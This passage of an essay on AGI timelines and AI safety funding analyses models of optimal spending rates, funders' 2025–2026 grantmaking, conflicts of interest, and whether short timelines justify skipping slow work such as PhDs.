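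Other attempts at persuasion have had mixed results. Noah Wilson described a pilot study on LessWrong in which 52% of participants said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risk after reading a three-minute article about superintelligence. Participants may give the answer they think the researcher wants, so this figure is probably too high. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) tested AI safety readings on AI experts and found only a slight increase in concern, too small to distinguish from chance. Experts have usually heard the arguments before, so a single reading may be less likely to change their minds.

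### What could a fundraiser expect from a short timeline?

If a charity with 10,000 past donors on its mailing list got the same results as DanChurchAid, an email with a ten-day deadline would bring in about 35 gifts. A reminder would bring in about 18 more but cause about 150 more people to unsubscribe. Shortening the deadline from ten days to three would probably change very little. These experiments give the charity no reason to expect more gifts from replacing "AGI by 2035" with "AGI by 2029", and the American survey suggests that some readers might find the earlier date less believable.

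Fundraisers may still believe that urgency works, and the charge about incentives depends only on that belief. An organization that announces a deadline and then receives many donations on the last day will naturally credit the deadline. Without a comparison group, it can't tell whether the same people would have given anyway. Motivated reasoning could therefore push an organization towards short timelines even if they raise no extra money.

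The average effect of a message can also be small even when a few people respond very strongly. A few hundred committed supporters, or one as generous as the viewer who helped Shapira hire a producer, can keep an AI safety group going, so it doesn't need to alarm the average American. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people already in the AI safety community are unusual because they can hear that everyone may die and remain effective. A message that wins over one reader in 100 and puts off the rest would look like a failure in a survey, but it could be an excellent way to find donors and recruits.

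Large donors decide differently from the people in these experiments. The Danes gave small sums within a day or two of reading a message, or forgot about it. A foundation's staff may study a grant for months, so they are unlikely to forget it, and a closing date does little to make up for a weak proposal. A threat date can still affect their decision through the argument it supports, as it did for Karnofsky in 2016. But they can also ask why a group that expects AGI in 2029 wants money for a project that will finish in 2031.

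Extending the findings to careers takes more guesswork. The New Zealand experiment comes closest to volunteering, but it involved only five minutes of people's time. Few people forget to choose a career, so the mechanisms behind the charity results probably matter less. Applying for a fellowship, however, benefits the applicant as well as the cause, so it is more like Tversky and Shafir's paid questionnaire. Students in that study responded far more often when they had five days than when they had no deadline. If the comparison holds, a firm closing date could get more people to finish their applications without relying on a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

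Training programmes could cheaply test how the predicted date of a threat affects recruitment. They could advertise a course to some people with "a 10% chance of AGI by 2028" and to others with "a 50% chance by 2034", taking both figures from the same forecast so that both statements are accurate. They could then compare how many people applied, how good the applicants were and how many still worked in the field two years later. 80,000 Hours already planned to test different framings on its website, so it may be well placed to try this.

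## How fast should donors spend if AGI may be near?

A charity that sincerely expects AGI in 2029 has a good reason to ask for money this year, because money that arrives in 2030 would be too late. A charity exploiting the date would make the same request, so the request alone is no evidence of good or bad faith. Donors who accept a near date still have to decide how much of their capital to give away each year, which a few researchers have tried to work out.

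### A simple rule

The figures here come from an invented example in which a funder has a fixed fortune to spend on making AI safer. The funder values spending logarithmically, so doubling a year's budget adds the same value whether it goes from $1 million to $2 million or from $100 million to $200 million. It gets nothing from money left over when AGI arrives. It also values spending in each year slightly less than in the year before for reasons other than AGI, such as the chance that a war or a pandemic makes its work irrelevant.

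The best share of its capital for this funder to spend each year is:

spending rate = other yearly discount + hazard rate

The hazard rate is the chance that AGI arrives in the next year, given that it hasn't arrived yet. If it stays constant, it equals 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the median number of years until AGI. A median of 5 years means a hazard rate of about 13.9% a year, and a median of 20 years means about 3.5%. If the funder adds a 1% annual discount for other reasons, it should spend 14.9% of its remaining capital each year with the 5-year median and 4.5% with the 20-year median. If it starts with $1 billion, its first-year budget is $149 million or $45 million.

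Investment returns don't appear in the formula. A higher return makes waiting more rewarding, but it also makes the funder richer and so able to spend more today. With logarithmic utility, these two effects cancel exactly.

The fundraiser is right that a near date is a reason for this funder to give faster, but the median isn't enough to set the rate. The invented forecaster gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2034 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2044 or never. If that last 25% is spread evenly over the ten years after 2044, then under a version of the rule for changing hazard rates, the funder should spend about 9% of capital in the first year. If the 25% is all for "never", the figure drops to about 3%, because the funder must keep something back for a very long future. Appeals that mention a date usually mention an early one, but this funder also needs to know how likely AGI is to come late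 or never.

The example leaves out most of what makes the real decision hard. It assumes a year's spending does its good that year, but research builds up over time and often takes years to produce anything. It leaves out other funders and assumes there are always more projects worth paying for. The funder in the example can't delay AGI, which is what PauseAI and ControlAI want money to do. The example also assumes a budget does equal good whether AGI comes early or late. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) examines the common claim that it does more good if AGI comes early.

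### Research, influence and competition

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a much more detailed model, in which a single funder controls all the money for AI safety and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Each year the funder can buy research, buy influence or save. Research covers technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI systems. Influence is the ability to affect how companies develop AGI, for instance through personal connections or laws.

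With Cook and Corlouer's best guesses filled in, three equations describe how the stocks change each year:

- Change in money = investment growth − research spending − influence spending
- Change in research = (research spending)^0.3 − 3% of existing research
- Change in influence = (influence spending)^0.2 × (existing influence)^0.3 × competition factor − 25% of existing influence

Spending has diminishing returns because it is raised to powers below one. Doubling a year's research spending produces only 23% more new research, and doubling influence spending produces 15% more new influence. Research loses value slowly as AI techniques change. Influence fades much faster, and half of it is gone in about 2.8 years. However, people who already have some influence find it easier to gain more.

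The competition factor represents how influence gets more expensive as other groups try to sway the same companies. Cook and Corlouer set it at 1 for 2015 and 0.6 for 2022, and have it eventually fall to 0.02, when a given amount of spending buys a fiftieth of the influence it bought in 2015. A funder who expects this decline has a reason to spend soon even if AGI is decades away.

In Cook and Corlouer's model, a funder starts with $4 billion, which grows by 20% a year at first and by about 8.5% in the long run. Research and influence combine into a measure of preparedness, and each can partly make up for a lack of the other. The chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. If AGI had arrived in 2022, the funder would have had a 10% chance of success in the medium case and 25% in the easy case. A computer then searches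 for the spending schedule that gives the highest average chance of success across the years in which AGI might arrive, with a 2% yearly discount for other catastrophes.

Cook and Corlouer's main results assume no warning that AGI is about to arrive, but they also consider a funder that gets a late warning, which they call a fire alarm. The funder can then quickly spend some of its savings, though they expect rushed research money to achieve very little. Being able to spend 10% of the money over a final six months raised the model's measure of success by 36%. They were surprised that the prospect of a warning also increased the best rate of spending beforehand.

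The table shows the best average spending per year from 2022 to 2030, as a share of capital.

| How hard it is to make AGI go well | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

The bottom row has ranges because Cook and Corlouer give different figures in different places. They tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that the community was spending at most 3%.

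A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is near but slower spending if it is far off. The S-shaped curve probably explains this. A funder with decades to prepare can save until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the curve, but a funder with eight years has no time to save.

Getting the timing right helps, though less than the range of spending rates might suggest. The best schedule beat spending a constant 4% a year by 39% in the medium case with a 2030 median, but by less than 2% in the hard case with a 2050 median. It was usually 5% to 15% better than spending only investment growth. In the model, that gain is about as useful as starting with between a tenth and a third more money.

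The 35% figure also depends on fixing the model's inputs, of which there are around 40, in advance. In an appendix, Cook and Corlouer instead drew nearly all the inputs at random from plausible ranges. The best fixed rate was then 4% to 6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. They ran too few samples to be confident of these results, but a funder who is unsure of its timeline should probably give them more weight than the 35%. A fundraiser who told donors that "models recommend spending up to 35% a year" would be presenting the evidence selectively.

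### What readers objected to

One reader, who had modelled the timing of donations himself, thought the approach was roughly right for someone who controls the entire AI safety budget. Most donors control a small part of it and have to guess how the others will react. If a small donor spends faster, a large one may hold back, and total spending may hardly change. Cook replied that AI safety funders share a goal and so behave roughly like a single funder. This was more plausible in 2022, when two fortunes dominated the field's funding, than it will be if many AI company employees start giving.

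The same reader found mistakes that he thought made the model's numbers unreliable. One is that the value of money spent after a late warning depends on the units. Cook and Corlouer wanted research spending to have lower returns after the warning, so they lowered the exponent from 0.3 to 0.05. This works if $500 million is measured in millions, since 500^0.05 is about 1.4 and 500^0.3 is about 6.5. But if it is measured in billions, 0.5^0.05 is about 0.97 and 0.5^0.3 is about 0.81, so spending after the warning looks more effective. Cook replied that the main results include no late warning and so avoid this problem, but he hadn't yet checked the other errors. The surprising claims about warnings are therefore less reliable than the results in the table.

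Another commenter was tempted by the conclusion that the whole movement could do up to 35% more good just by lowering its standards for grants until it spent enough. But lowering them that far seemed clearly terrible to the commenter, so something in the model had to be wrong. Perhaps the movement would get a reputation for extravagance, or perhaps funders had already funded everything that seemed worthwhile. The model assumes that there is always another project to fund that is only slightly worse than the last. The possible shortage of good projects seems the most practical objection, because funders can't fix it by revising their timelines.

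Cook and Corlouer also admitted that they barely accounted for safety research that other people would do anyway, which matters most if AGI is far off. They acknowledged assuming that spending doesn't affect when AGI arrives, so the table offers little guidance to donors funding a campaign for a pause.

Another problem with the starting figures soon emerged. More than half of the $32.3 billion counted as effective altruist wealth was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, less than three weeks after publication. In the main model, savings grow steadily every year, but the collapse showed that money a funder holds back can disappear. That risk is another reason to give sooner, unrelated to AGI.

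### Is money still useful after AGI?

Michael Dickens had earlier built a simpler model in which the best spending rate was never more than 5% a year, even with a very short timeline. In his model, the world needs some unknown amount of safety research before AGI arrives. If donors have paid for enough of it, humanity survives and they can use their remaining money to do good. If they haven't, everyone dies. Donors decide once a decade how much to spend and invest the rest.

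According to Dickens, donors should spend at most about 3% a year if the median AGI date is around 2050. If the median is 100 years away, they should spend nothing for the first 50 years and then about 1% a year. If it is ten years away, they should spend 5% a year for the first decade and then 1% or 2% if AGI still hasn't arrived.

Cook and Corlouer recommend rates five to seven times as high for a median of 2030, which was eight years away when they wrote. Much of the gap probably comes from different assumptions about leftover money. Cook and Corlouer's funder, like the one in the simple rule, cares only about making AGI go well and has no use for savings afterwards, while Dickens's donors value what they have left. He reports that in an earlier draft, which gave leftover money no value, donors spent a much larger share each decade and sometimes the whole budget at once.

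AGI might make everyone so rich that charitable savings no longer matter, or a fortune might have more influence than ever in the years just after AGI arrives. Dickens raised both possibilities, and nobody knows which is right. A donor can therefore accept a charity's date for AGI and still reasonably reject its conclusion about how fast to give.

The models at least imply that donors should spend faster if AGI is near. Dickens wanted to check that this idea wasn't simply bad intuition about compound growth, and his model supported it but did little to settle how much faster donors should spend. He regarded the model as a toy with many unrealistic simplifications, and pointed out that money can't instantly turn into research.

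### How much is a better forecast worth?

*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) uses the more detailed model to estimate how much a funder gains by correcting its timeline. It compares a short forecast (median 2027) with a medium one from the forecasting site Metaculus (median 2039).

According to Cook's summary, a funder who is almost certain of the medium forecast and learns that the short one is right can do 40% better by changing its schedule, while a funder who makes the opposite correction can do 20% better. The summary has probably swapped the two cases. In his worked example, if the short forecast is right, moving from the 2039 schedule to the 2027 schedule raises the funder's score (roughly its chance of success, with later successes counting for less) from 0.178 to 0.213, or 20%. If the medium forecast is right, the opposite move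 raises it from 0.127 to 0.172, or 35%. Cook also writes that people who are highly confident in short timelines, and wrong, have the most to gain.

Under the simple rule, too much confidence in a near date also does more damage than too little. A funder that spends 4.5% a year when 14.9% would be right does as badly as if it had lost about 40% of its money at the start. A funder that spends 14.9% when 4.5% would be right does as badly as if it had lost about two-thirds. These figures assume that neither funder notices its mistake. A funder that has saved too much can spend faster if it notices in time, but it can't recover money it has already spent.

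Cook found that revising the spending schedule brings little or no benefit when a funder's confidence in the short forecast changes by less than ten percentage points. Even moving from 40% to 60% confidence makes very little difference. A funder's overall median date for AGI is 2033 if they give the short forecast a 25% chance of being right, 2030 at 50%, and 2028 at 75%. Cook was less sure of these results than of the original ones.

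Under the simple rule, a funder loses little by spending at slightly the wrong rate. If the median wait for AGI drops from eight years to six, the best spending rate rises from 9.7% to 12.6%. But a funder that misses the change and keeps spending at 9.7% loses only as much as if it had started with 3% less money.

A charity that says "our median has moved from 2034 to 2032, so please give now" is therefore overstating how much the revision matters. If donors should give now, they had almost as much reason to give before the revision. A move from 20 years away to 5 should change a funder's plans, but a charity that announces one needs to show strong evidence for it, because a funder who is wrongly persuaded could lose a great deal.

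Cook also noticed that the community was spending so little in 2022 that even the medium forecast, with its median of 2039, supported spending more. A charity could have used that forecast to persuade donors to speed up, and donors could have agreed without first settling an argument about 2027.

### What funders did in 2025 and 2026

A commenter on Dickens's model suggested that Coefficient Giving spent more when it found good projects, rather than basing its savings rate on its timelines. By 2026 it was also citing timelines. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026, reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and had committed $352 million in August alone.

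| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion | Its own projection, September 2026 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million | About $350 million | Manifund's estimate, mid-2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | About $250 million | Manifund's estimate, mid-2026 |
| Macroscopic | About $30 million | $100 million | Its own job advert, mid-2026 |
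| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.9 million | $20–40 million | Its own estimate for its 2026 rounds |

Longview, which mostly advises wealthy donors, more than doubled its giving between 2024 and 2025. Manifund estimated Longview's 2026 giving at $350 million by doubling the increase in the running total on Longview's website between the end of 2025 and June 2026. A few large grants early in the year would make that estimate too high.

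The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money for the investor Jaan Tallinn, hasn't sped up. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) puts the expected total for the 2025 round at $34.92 million, and the fund expects to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in 2026. Tallinn has worried about AI for a long time, and a funder who already had short timelines would have less reason to adjust its budget when other people's timelines changed.

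These figures are amounts, but the models are about shares of capital, which are harder to work out. Forbes India's *Change agents*, a profile that seems to date from late 2025, puts Dustin Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion and the assets of Good Ventures, his foundation with Cari Tuna, at about $10 billion. The couple gave more than $600 million to all causes in fiscal 2025, or about 3% of the combined $21 billion. They have said they want to give away the vast majority of their fortune as quickly as they can, but it keeps growing.

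Nobody has said how much of the $21 billion is for AI safety. Cook and Corlouer assumed in 2022 that the community would devote about 15% of its money to AI risk. At that share, Coefficient's commitments would be about 11% of the AI safety capital in 2025 and 32% in 2026, close to the fastest schedule in their table. At a 50% share, they would be about 3% and 10%. Some grants cover several years, and some of the money comes from other donors. Coefficient is clearly spending much faster than before, but an outsider can't tell which timeline its spending rate implies.

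### The reasons they gave

In a post, Coefficient Giving's head of AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking gives two main reasons for the urgency of the organization's AI work. Many experts now expect transformative AI sooner, and so does the writer, who cites rapid progress in capabilities, AI agents that write code, AI companies' revenue and personal daily use of AI. The writer is uncertain about the forecasts and thinks that "most of our work is worth doing even under long timelines".

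The other reason is that Coefficient expects a wave of new donors. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so Coefficient wants them to grow before the money arrives. It argues that resources received today are worth more than those received in two years. This would hold even if AGI were 30 years away.

Coefficient's giving to global health helps separate these reasons. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) announced on 30 November that Coefficient and Good Ventures would give $4.5 billion from 2026 to 2028 to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for cost-effective ways to save lives. He explains that more donors are coming, that charities need time to expand, and that Moskovitz and Tuna have long wanted to give faster. He says nothing about when AGI will arrive. If the same funder is speeding up its malaria grants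 for these reasons, its AI grants would probably have grown a good deal without any change in timelines.

Coefficient Giving's plans also changed quickly. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (12 March 2026), Alexander Berger wrote that people with short timelines had made much more accurate predictions than he had, but he warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026 because staff might spend their time creating new organisations that could absorb more money later. Six months later, Coefficient expected its AI safety commitments to nearly triple. It had shortened its investigations and usually needed only one person besides the lead grantmaker to approve a grant. Twelve days after the first conversation about an institute for mathematicians working on AI safety, it agreed to give $10 million towards it.

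A 12-day decision makes sense if AGI may be three years away, but it leaves less time for the close examination that makes specialist funders hard to scare with a short AGI timeline. Coefficient hedges by having one team plan for transformative AI within the next few years while its other AI teams work across a range of timelines.

The OpenAI Foundation is spending much more slowly for its size. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reported in March that the foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion and that it would spend at least $1 billion in 2026 across all its programmes. That is about 0.8% of its capital, less than the simple rule gives for a funder certain that AGI would never come. The foundation may be unable to sell its shares quickly, and it expects to spend some of its money on curing diseases, which will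 still be worth doing after AGI. It also has to build up its giving from only about $7.6 million in 2024.

Staff at AI companies could affect total funding more than any of these funders. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported on 4 September that a further $40 billion a year depended on two companies' stock-market listings. Manifund's table adds up to only about $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting, so the $40 billion presumably includes giving to many other causes. It is unclear how much staff have given so far.

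If even part of that money reaches AI safety, the case for giving beforehand is stronger. Under the returns Cook and Corlouer assumed, an extra dollar for research achieves about a fifth as much in a year when the field spends ten times as much. Small donors could therefore reasonably hurry to give before the listings, whatever they think about 2029.

### Who gains from a shorter timeline?

Grant recipients gain when funders adopt a shorter timeline. If a $1 billion fund follows the simple rule and its applicants persuade it to cut its median timeline from 20 years to 5, they have an extra $104 million to compete for in the first year. The faster-spending fund pays out more each year for about eleven and a half years. After that, the slower one pays out more because it has kept more of its capital. Organisations that exist today therefore get most of the benefit, and those that would have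 applied in 2040 can't yet argue for a longer timeline.

This doesn't make grantees' forecasts wrong. The people who know most about AI safety often work on it for a living, and a funder that ignored them would lose their expertise. But the conflict of interest extends to research on spending. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies the worst outcomes that advanced AI could cause, published Cook and Corlouer's model and helped pay for it. *Center on Long-Term Risk annual review and fundraiser 2025* reports that Cook became the center's head in January 2025 and that the center hoped to raise $400,000 for its 2026 budget. Cook and Corlouer made their model public so that others could enter their own numbers. That is a good safeguard, though few donors are likely to go through 40 inputs.

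Grantees sometimes evaluate grants too. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, among its twelve evaluators, in the same year the fund offered to match gifts to MIRI. Recusal rules could keep evaluators from judging their own group, but they would still bring their AGI timelines to discussions of other groups. The fund names nine of the twelve evaluators, so donors can see most of the possible conflicts of interest.

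Donors can partly check whether a group believes its stated timeline by looking at its finances. A group that expects AGI by 2029 has little reason to ask for an endowment or sign a 15-year lease.

Funders could also settle on a timeline before they read applications, with help from forecasters who have no stake in the answer. That is difficult for Coefficient Giving, because it pays for much of the forecasting. Its September post describes a $68 million, three-year grant to Epoch AI, which measures AI progress. In March, Berger had cited Epoch's index as a sign that progress wasn't slowing. Epoch has less interest in short timelines than a campaign group does, since funders would still want its measurements if progress stalled. But Epoch is using the grant to roughly triple its capacity, and funders might not want that many measurements if progress stalled.

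## What do short timelines cost the field if AGI takes longer?

A funder that spends as if AGI were coming in 2029 will have less money left if it comes in 2040. The field could also run short of experienced researchers by then, since training them takes years and seems less worthwhile to anyone who expects AGI in 2029. A group can cause these problems by planning around a near date, even if it never mentions the date in public. Publicising a near date may do other damage even if the date is right, such as drawing investors towards the companies that safety groups worry about.

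### Study or start?

A hypothetical newcomer could join an AI safety group today and produce one unit of useful work a year, or study for five years, producing nothing in that time, and then produce three units a year. In this example, only work done before AGI arrives counts.

If AGI is T years away, starting work now yields T units, while studying for five years first yields 3 × (T − 5) units, provided T is more than 5. Studying first therefore yields more if AGI is more than seven and a half years away.

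The newcomer doesn't know T. Suppose AGI will come in either 3 years or 15.

| Choice | Units if AGI comes in 3 years | Units if AGI comes in 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Start now | 3 | 15 |
| Study first | 0 | 30 |

Compared with starting work now, studying produces 3 fewer units if AGI arrives early and 15 more if it arrives late. Studying therefore has the higher expected output unless the chance of early arrival exceeds 15/18, or about 83%. Someone who puts that chance at 60% has a median timeline of three years but should still study, because the expected output is 12 units from studying and 7.8 from starting now. Skipping the degree can therefore be a mistake even if AGI will probably arrive before the student graduates.

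The threshold is lower if work does more good when AGI comes early. If a unit of work does L times as much good in that case, starting now is the better choice once the chance of early AGI exceeds 5 ÷ (5 + L). That is 71% when L is 2, 50% when L is 5 and 33% when L is 10.

Real forecasts cover far more than two dates. The hypothetical forecaster with a median of 2034 also gives a 25% chance to 2035–2044 and 25% to later or never. If we ignore any work done more than 20 years from now, starting yields about 10.6 expected units on that forecast and studying yields about 18.6. Starting would be the better choice only if work did at least about seven times as much good if AGI came by the end of 2033 as it would if AGI came later.

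These results depend heavily on the assumption that study triples a person's output. If study only doubles output, it is the better choice only when AGI is more than ten years away, and the 83% threshold falls to 62.5%.

Alex Lawsen (2023), in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, argued that people should worry less about the median date and more about how well they suit a particular PhD. In one example, delaying a career by six years leaves 45% of its value, so the delay is worthwhile if it slightly more than doubles the person's impact. A reader objected that this ignored how much more early work is worth in a growing field, and estimated that a year of field-building is 10% to 20% more valuable if done one year sooner. With that adjustment, a hypothetical newcomer should study only if AGI is more than about 9 years away using the 10% figure, or 12.5 years using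 the 20% figure.

Lawsen replied that he had also left out considerations on the other side. A PhD replaces someone's most junior years of work rather than delaying their whole career, and work may still matter after AGI arrives. People can also aim their research better when they can see what AGI will look like. The overall balance of these considerations is hard to judge for people in general, which supports his advice to look at the individual.

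### What would the field drop first?

A field that planned for AGI in 2029 would first drop the work that takes longest to produce results. If a US university created a professorship in AI safety in 2027 and filled it in 2028, the new professor's first PhD students would finish in about 2034. New institutions and slow theoretical research would also be at risk.

Mentoring can be worthwhile even if AGI is only a few years away. Suppose a researcher who produces one unit of work a year spends a fifth of their time for two years training someone who would otherwise have worked on something else. The field loses 0.4 units. If the trainee then produces one unit a year, the field recovers that loss within five months of the training ending. In this example, cutting the mentoring makes sense only if AGI is less than about two and a half years away.

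In his essay for Forethought, Ord recalls hesitating to write *The Precipice*, his book on the biggest risks to humanity, because AGI might be too close. Many people working on those risks now tell him that it inspired them. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect and gives a one in five chance of transformative AI in that time, so he thinks a new book keeps 80% of its value. That is generous, because a book that starts having an effect a year before transformative AI arrives can do much less than one with 20 years of readers. He makes a more cautious guess about slow projects in general, which is that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time.

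Governments can also make plans that assume AGI will arrive sooner than it does. Ord says that American export controls on AI chips may have encouraged China to build a chip industry that could put the country ahead by 2035. He says the White House considered this while drafting the controls but was focused on shorter timelines.

There is little evidence that the field abandoned slow work in 2025 and 2026, and the clearest cases involve individuals. Futurism's *AGI In the Sky*, citing Forbes, reports that Alice Blair left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology partly because she feared that AGI might kill her before she graduated. She now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety and has no plans to return. An advocate of reprogenetics, here meaning the use of genetic technology to produce more intelligent people, complained that several funders had turned the work down because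 AGI was coming too soon for it to matter. That is a direct report of short timelines blocking slow research, but it comes from a disappointed applicant, and funders may have had other reasons for avoiding such a contentious subject.

Ord notices many more pleas for work aimed at very short timelines than for work aimed at long ones. He suspects that the field is betting on early AI rather than only hedging against it, but he isn't sure, because it is hard to see everything the field is doing. A reader of *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* also had the impression that the community neglects medium and long timelines.

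Other evidence points the opposite way. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* argues against doctorates for students who want to have an impact, but it opens by noting that many people who want to work on AI safety are planning one. Coefficient Giving's AI safety budget is growing rapidly and includes field-building, so slow work may be getting more money even if its share is shrinking. Complaints about haste also predate the 2025 forecasts. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, from 2024 or earlier, argues that newcomers undervalue doctorates as training for leading research, though it accepts that most jobs in the field don't need one.

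Settling the matter would require comparing doctoral applications, grant lengths and senior researchers' mentoring time before and after early 2025. Funders and training programmes probably already have much of this information.

### Probability times leverage

Some people accept that AGI may well come late but still want to plan for an early arrival, because they think their work would matter more in that case. William MacAskill and Mia Taylor examined this reasoning in a January 2026 note for Forethought, and recommend weighting each timeline by its probability times its leverage, meaning how much difference the work would make. They compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

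| Consideration | Why leverage may be higher if AI comes early | Why it may be higher if AI comes later |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Fewer people will have worked on the problem, so each one adds more | The field has time to gain money, researchers and knowledge |
| Danger | The risk of an AI takeover is higher, so there is more of it to remove | Humanity is more likely to keep control, so other improvements to the future are more likely to matter |
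| Influence | Safety researchers have close ties to today's leading AI companies | Slower progress gives institutions more warning and more time to respond |
| The world at the time | Authoritarian governments are likely to control less of the future | A tiny group is less likely to seize power during very rapid change |

The resources the field will have later depend partly on what it does now. MacAskill and Mia Taylor put the past growth of the effective altruism community at 10% to 25% a year. Ten more years at those rates would multiply its resources by between 2.6 and 9.3. But a community grows by recruiting and training people, so if everyone drops slow projects to prepare for 2027, it may have much less to work with in 2035.

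They also point out that preventing an AI takeover is worth only as much as the future it saves, which people arguing about leverage often miss. Each of them therefore estimated the chances that a world without a takeover would avoid four other failures: extreme concentration of power, another catastrophe, leaders with bad values, and a failure to think through or reconcile people's values. They then multiplied the four chances together.

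| Estimated value of the future, if there is no AI takeover | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

By these estimates, preventing a takeover is worth 29% to 54% more if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 than if that happens by 2027. Mia Taylor's figure for 2045 seems to be a mistake, because her four probabilities multiply to 0.157. Using 0.157 would make 2035 about 75% better than 2045 on her numbers, rather than the 93% given in the note, but would not change the ranking.

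Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to have equal leverage. If they also account for probability, giving the 2035 case a 30% chance and the 2027 case 10% (invented figures), the required cut rises to between 3.9 and 4.6 points.

MacAskill and Mia Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can act at once may well have more leverage if AGI arrives in 2027. Funders probably have more if it arrives in 2035, because nobody could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2027. For people trying to improve the future in other ways, they tentatively think leverage is greatest if AGI arrives in 2045. None of this gives newcomers much reason to hurry, since they lack the experience that makes immediate work so valuable. MacAskill and Taylor also rate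 outreach to school and university students as much less valuable if AGI arrives in 2027.

These numbers are too uncertain to rely on heavily. MacAskill's values are about a fifth to a third of Mia Taylor's, and she calls several of her inputs guesses. Both admit they might have rated the early case highest on a different day. The method is more useful than the result, because it shows that whether "short timelines have more leverage" depends on who is doing the work and what work they are doing.

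### The case for concentrating on the near date

The best reply to Ord came from the commenter on Forethought's *Broad Timelines* who thinks effort has more leverage if timelines are short. The commenter gives roughly a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years and 50% within five, and argues that work aimed at early AGI usually remains useful if AGI comes late, but that work aimed at late AGI often does little good if it comes early.

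This argument is right that a newcomer who starts work now produces something in either case: 3 units if AGI takes three years and 15 if it takes 15. Studying first would produce nothing in the early case but 30 units in the late one. Starting now therefore gains 3 units if AGI comes early and loses 15 if it comes late, so the argument succeeds only if the early case is very likely or those 3 units are unusually valuable.

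Ignoring this overlap can bias a plan towards study. *Aspiring AI safety researchers should argmax over AGI* asks newcomers to write down their chances of AGI in 2027, 2032 and 2042, their best plan for each year and how much each plan would reduce the risk. They then choose the plan for which probability times impact is highest. Under that rule, the invented newcomer would count only the 3 units that starting now yields in the early case and leave out the 15 it yields in the late one. They would choose to study unless the chance of the early case was above 91%, when the correct threshold is 83%.

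A stronger version of the near-date argument is that work for a late AGI date can wait until 2030, if AGI hasn't arrived by then. A report on a policy that no government will consider for ten years can wait, but training a senior researcher can't, because training that starts in 2030 won't finish until 2035 or later, however much money the field has by then.

If the near date is right, though, the slow work is mostly wasted. Students who start an American PhD in 2027 will be about a third of the way through it in 2029. Their supervisors will have spent time on them that could have gone into urgent research, and people will have founded institutions that never get to do much. That research would also have been done when the fewest people were working on the problem.

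Some people think the field already plans too much for long timelines. One person who has argued for years that AGI would arrive between 2026 and 2028 complained that others kept making plans for the 2030s, partly because it is hard to think of plans for so near a date. Another commenter on Ord's essay had seen almost no research on how to solve AI problems other than alignment if timelines are short. If that is right, the field could be calling for urgency while doing much of its research as if there were plenty of time.

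The decision also affects other causes. In the comments on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, a December 2025 post that is sceptical of near AGI, one reader argued that a 10% chance of transformative AI this decade is enough to justify effective altruists' current spending on it. Another replied that this depends on how likely transformative AI is in later decades and on the risk of other catastrophes, which money for nuclear disarmament might reduce. This reader thought 1% to 2% a year was a reasonable estimate of the risk from other catastrophes. That is about 10% to 18% over ten years, so deciding whether the spending is justified also requires estimates of how bad each outcome would be and how much spending would help.

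### Does a near date speed up the race?

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (2026), Gary Marcus argues that people who warned of imminent AGI accelerated what they hoped to slow. He says they gave AI companies free publicity, which helped make the companies rich, and persuaded the White House that the technology was critical to the nation's survival. He thinks the warnings were especially persuasive because the people making them seemed independent of the companies.

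Marcus's main example is a dispute between Anthropic and the American government. By his account, Amodei refused to let the government use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones with no human in control. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth rejected Amodei's conditions and signed a contract with OpenAI that Marcus considers full of loopholes. Marcus attributes Hegseth's aggression "perhaps in part" to the hype.

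The "perhaps" is necessary because a government can want surveillance tools and drones without believing that AGI is near, and Marcus offers no evidence of what Hegseth believed or who persuaded him. Heads of AI companies were also predicting AGI soon, and they had much larger audiences than most nonprofits have. But the argument doesn't depend on Marcus's view that the predicted dates were far too early, since an accurate forecast of AGI in 2029 could start a race just as easily as a false one.

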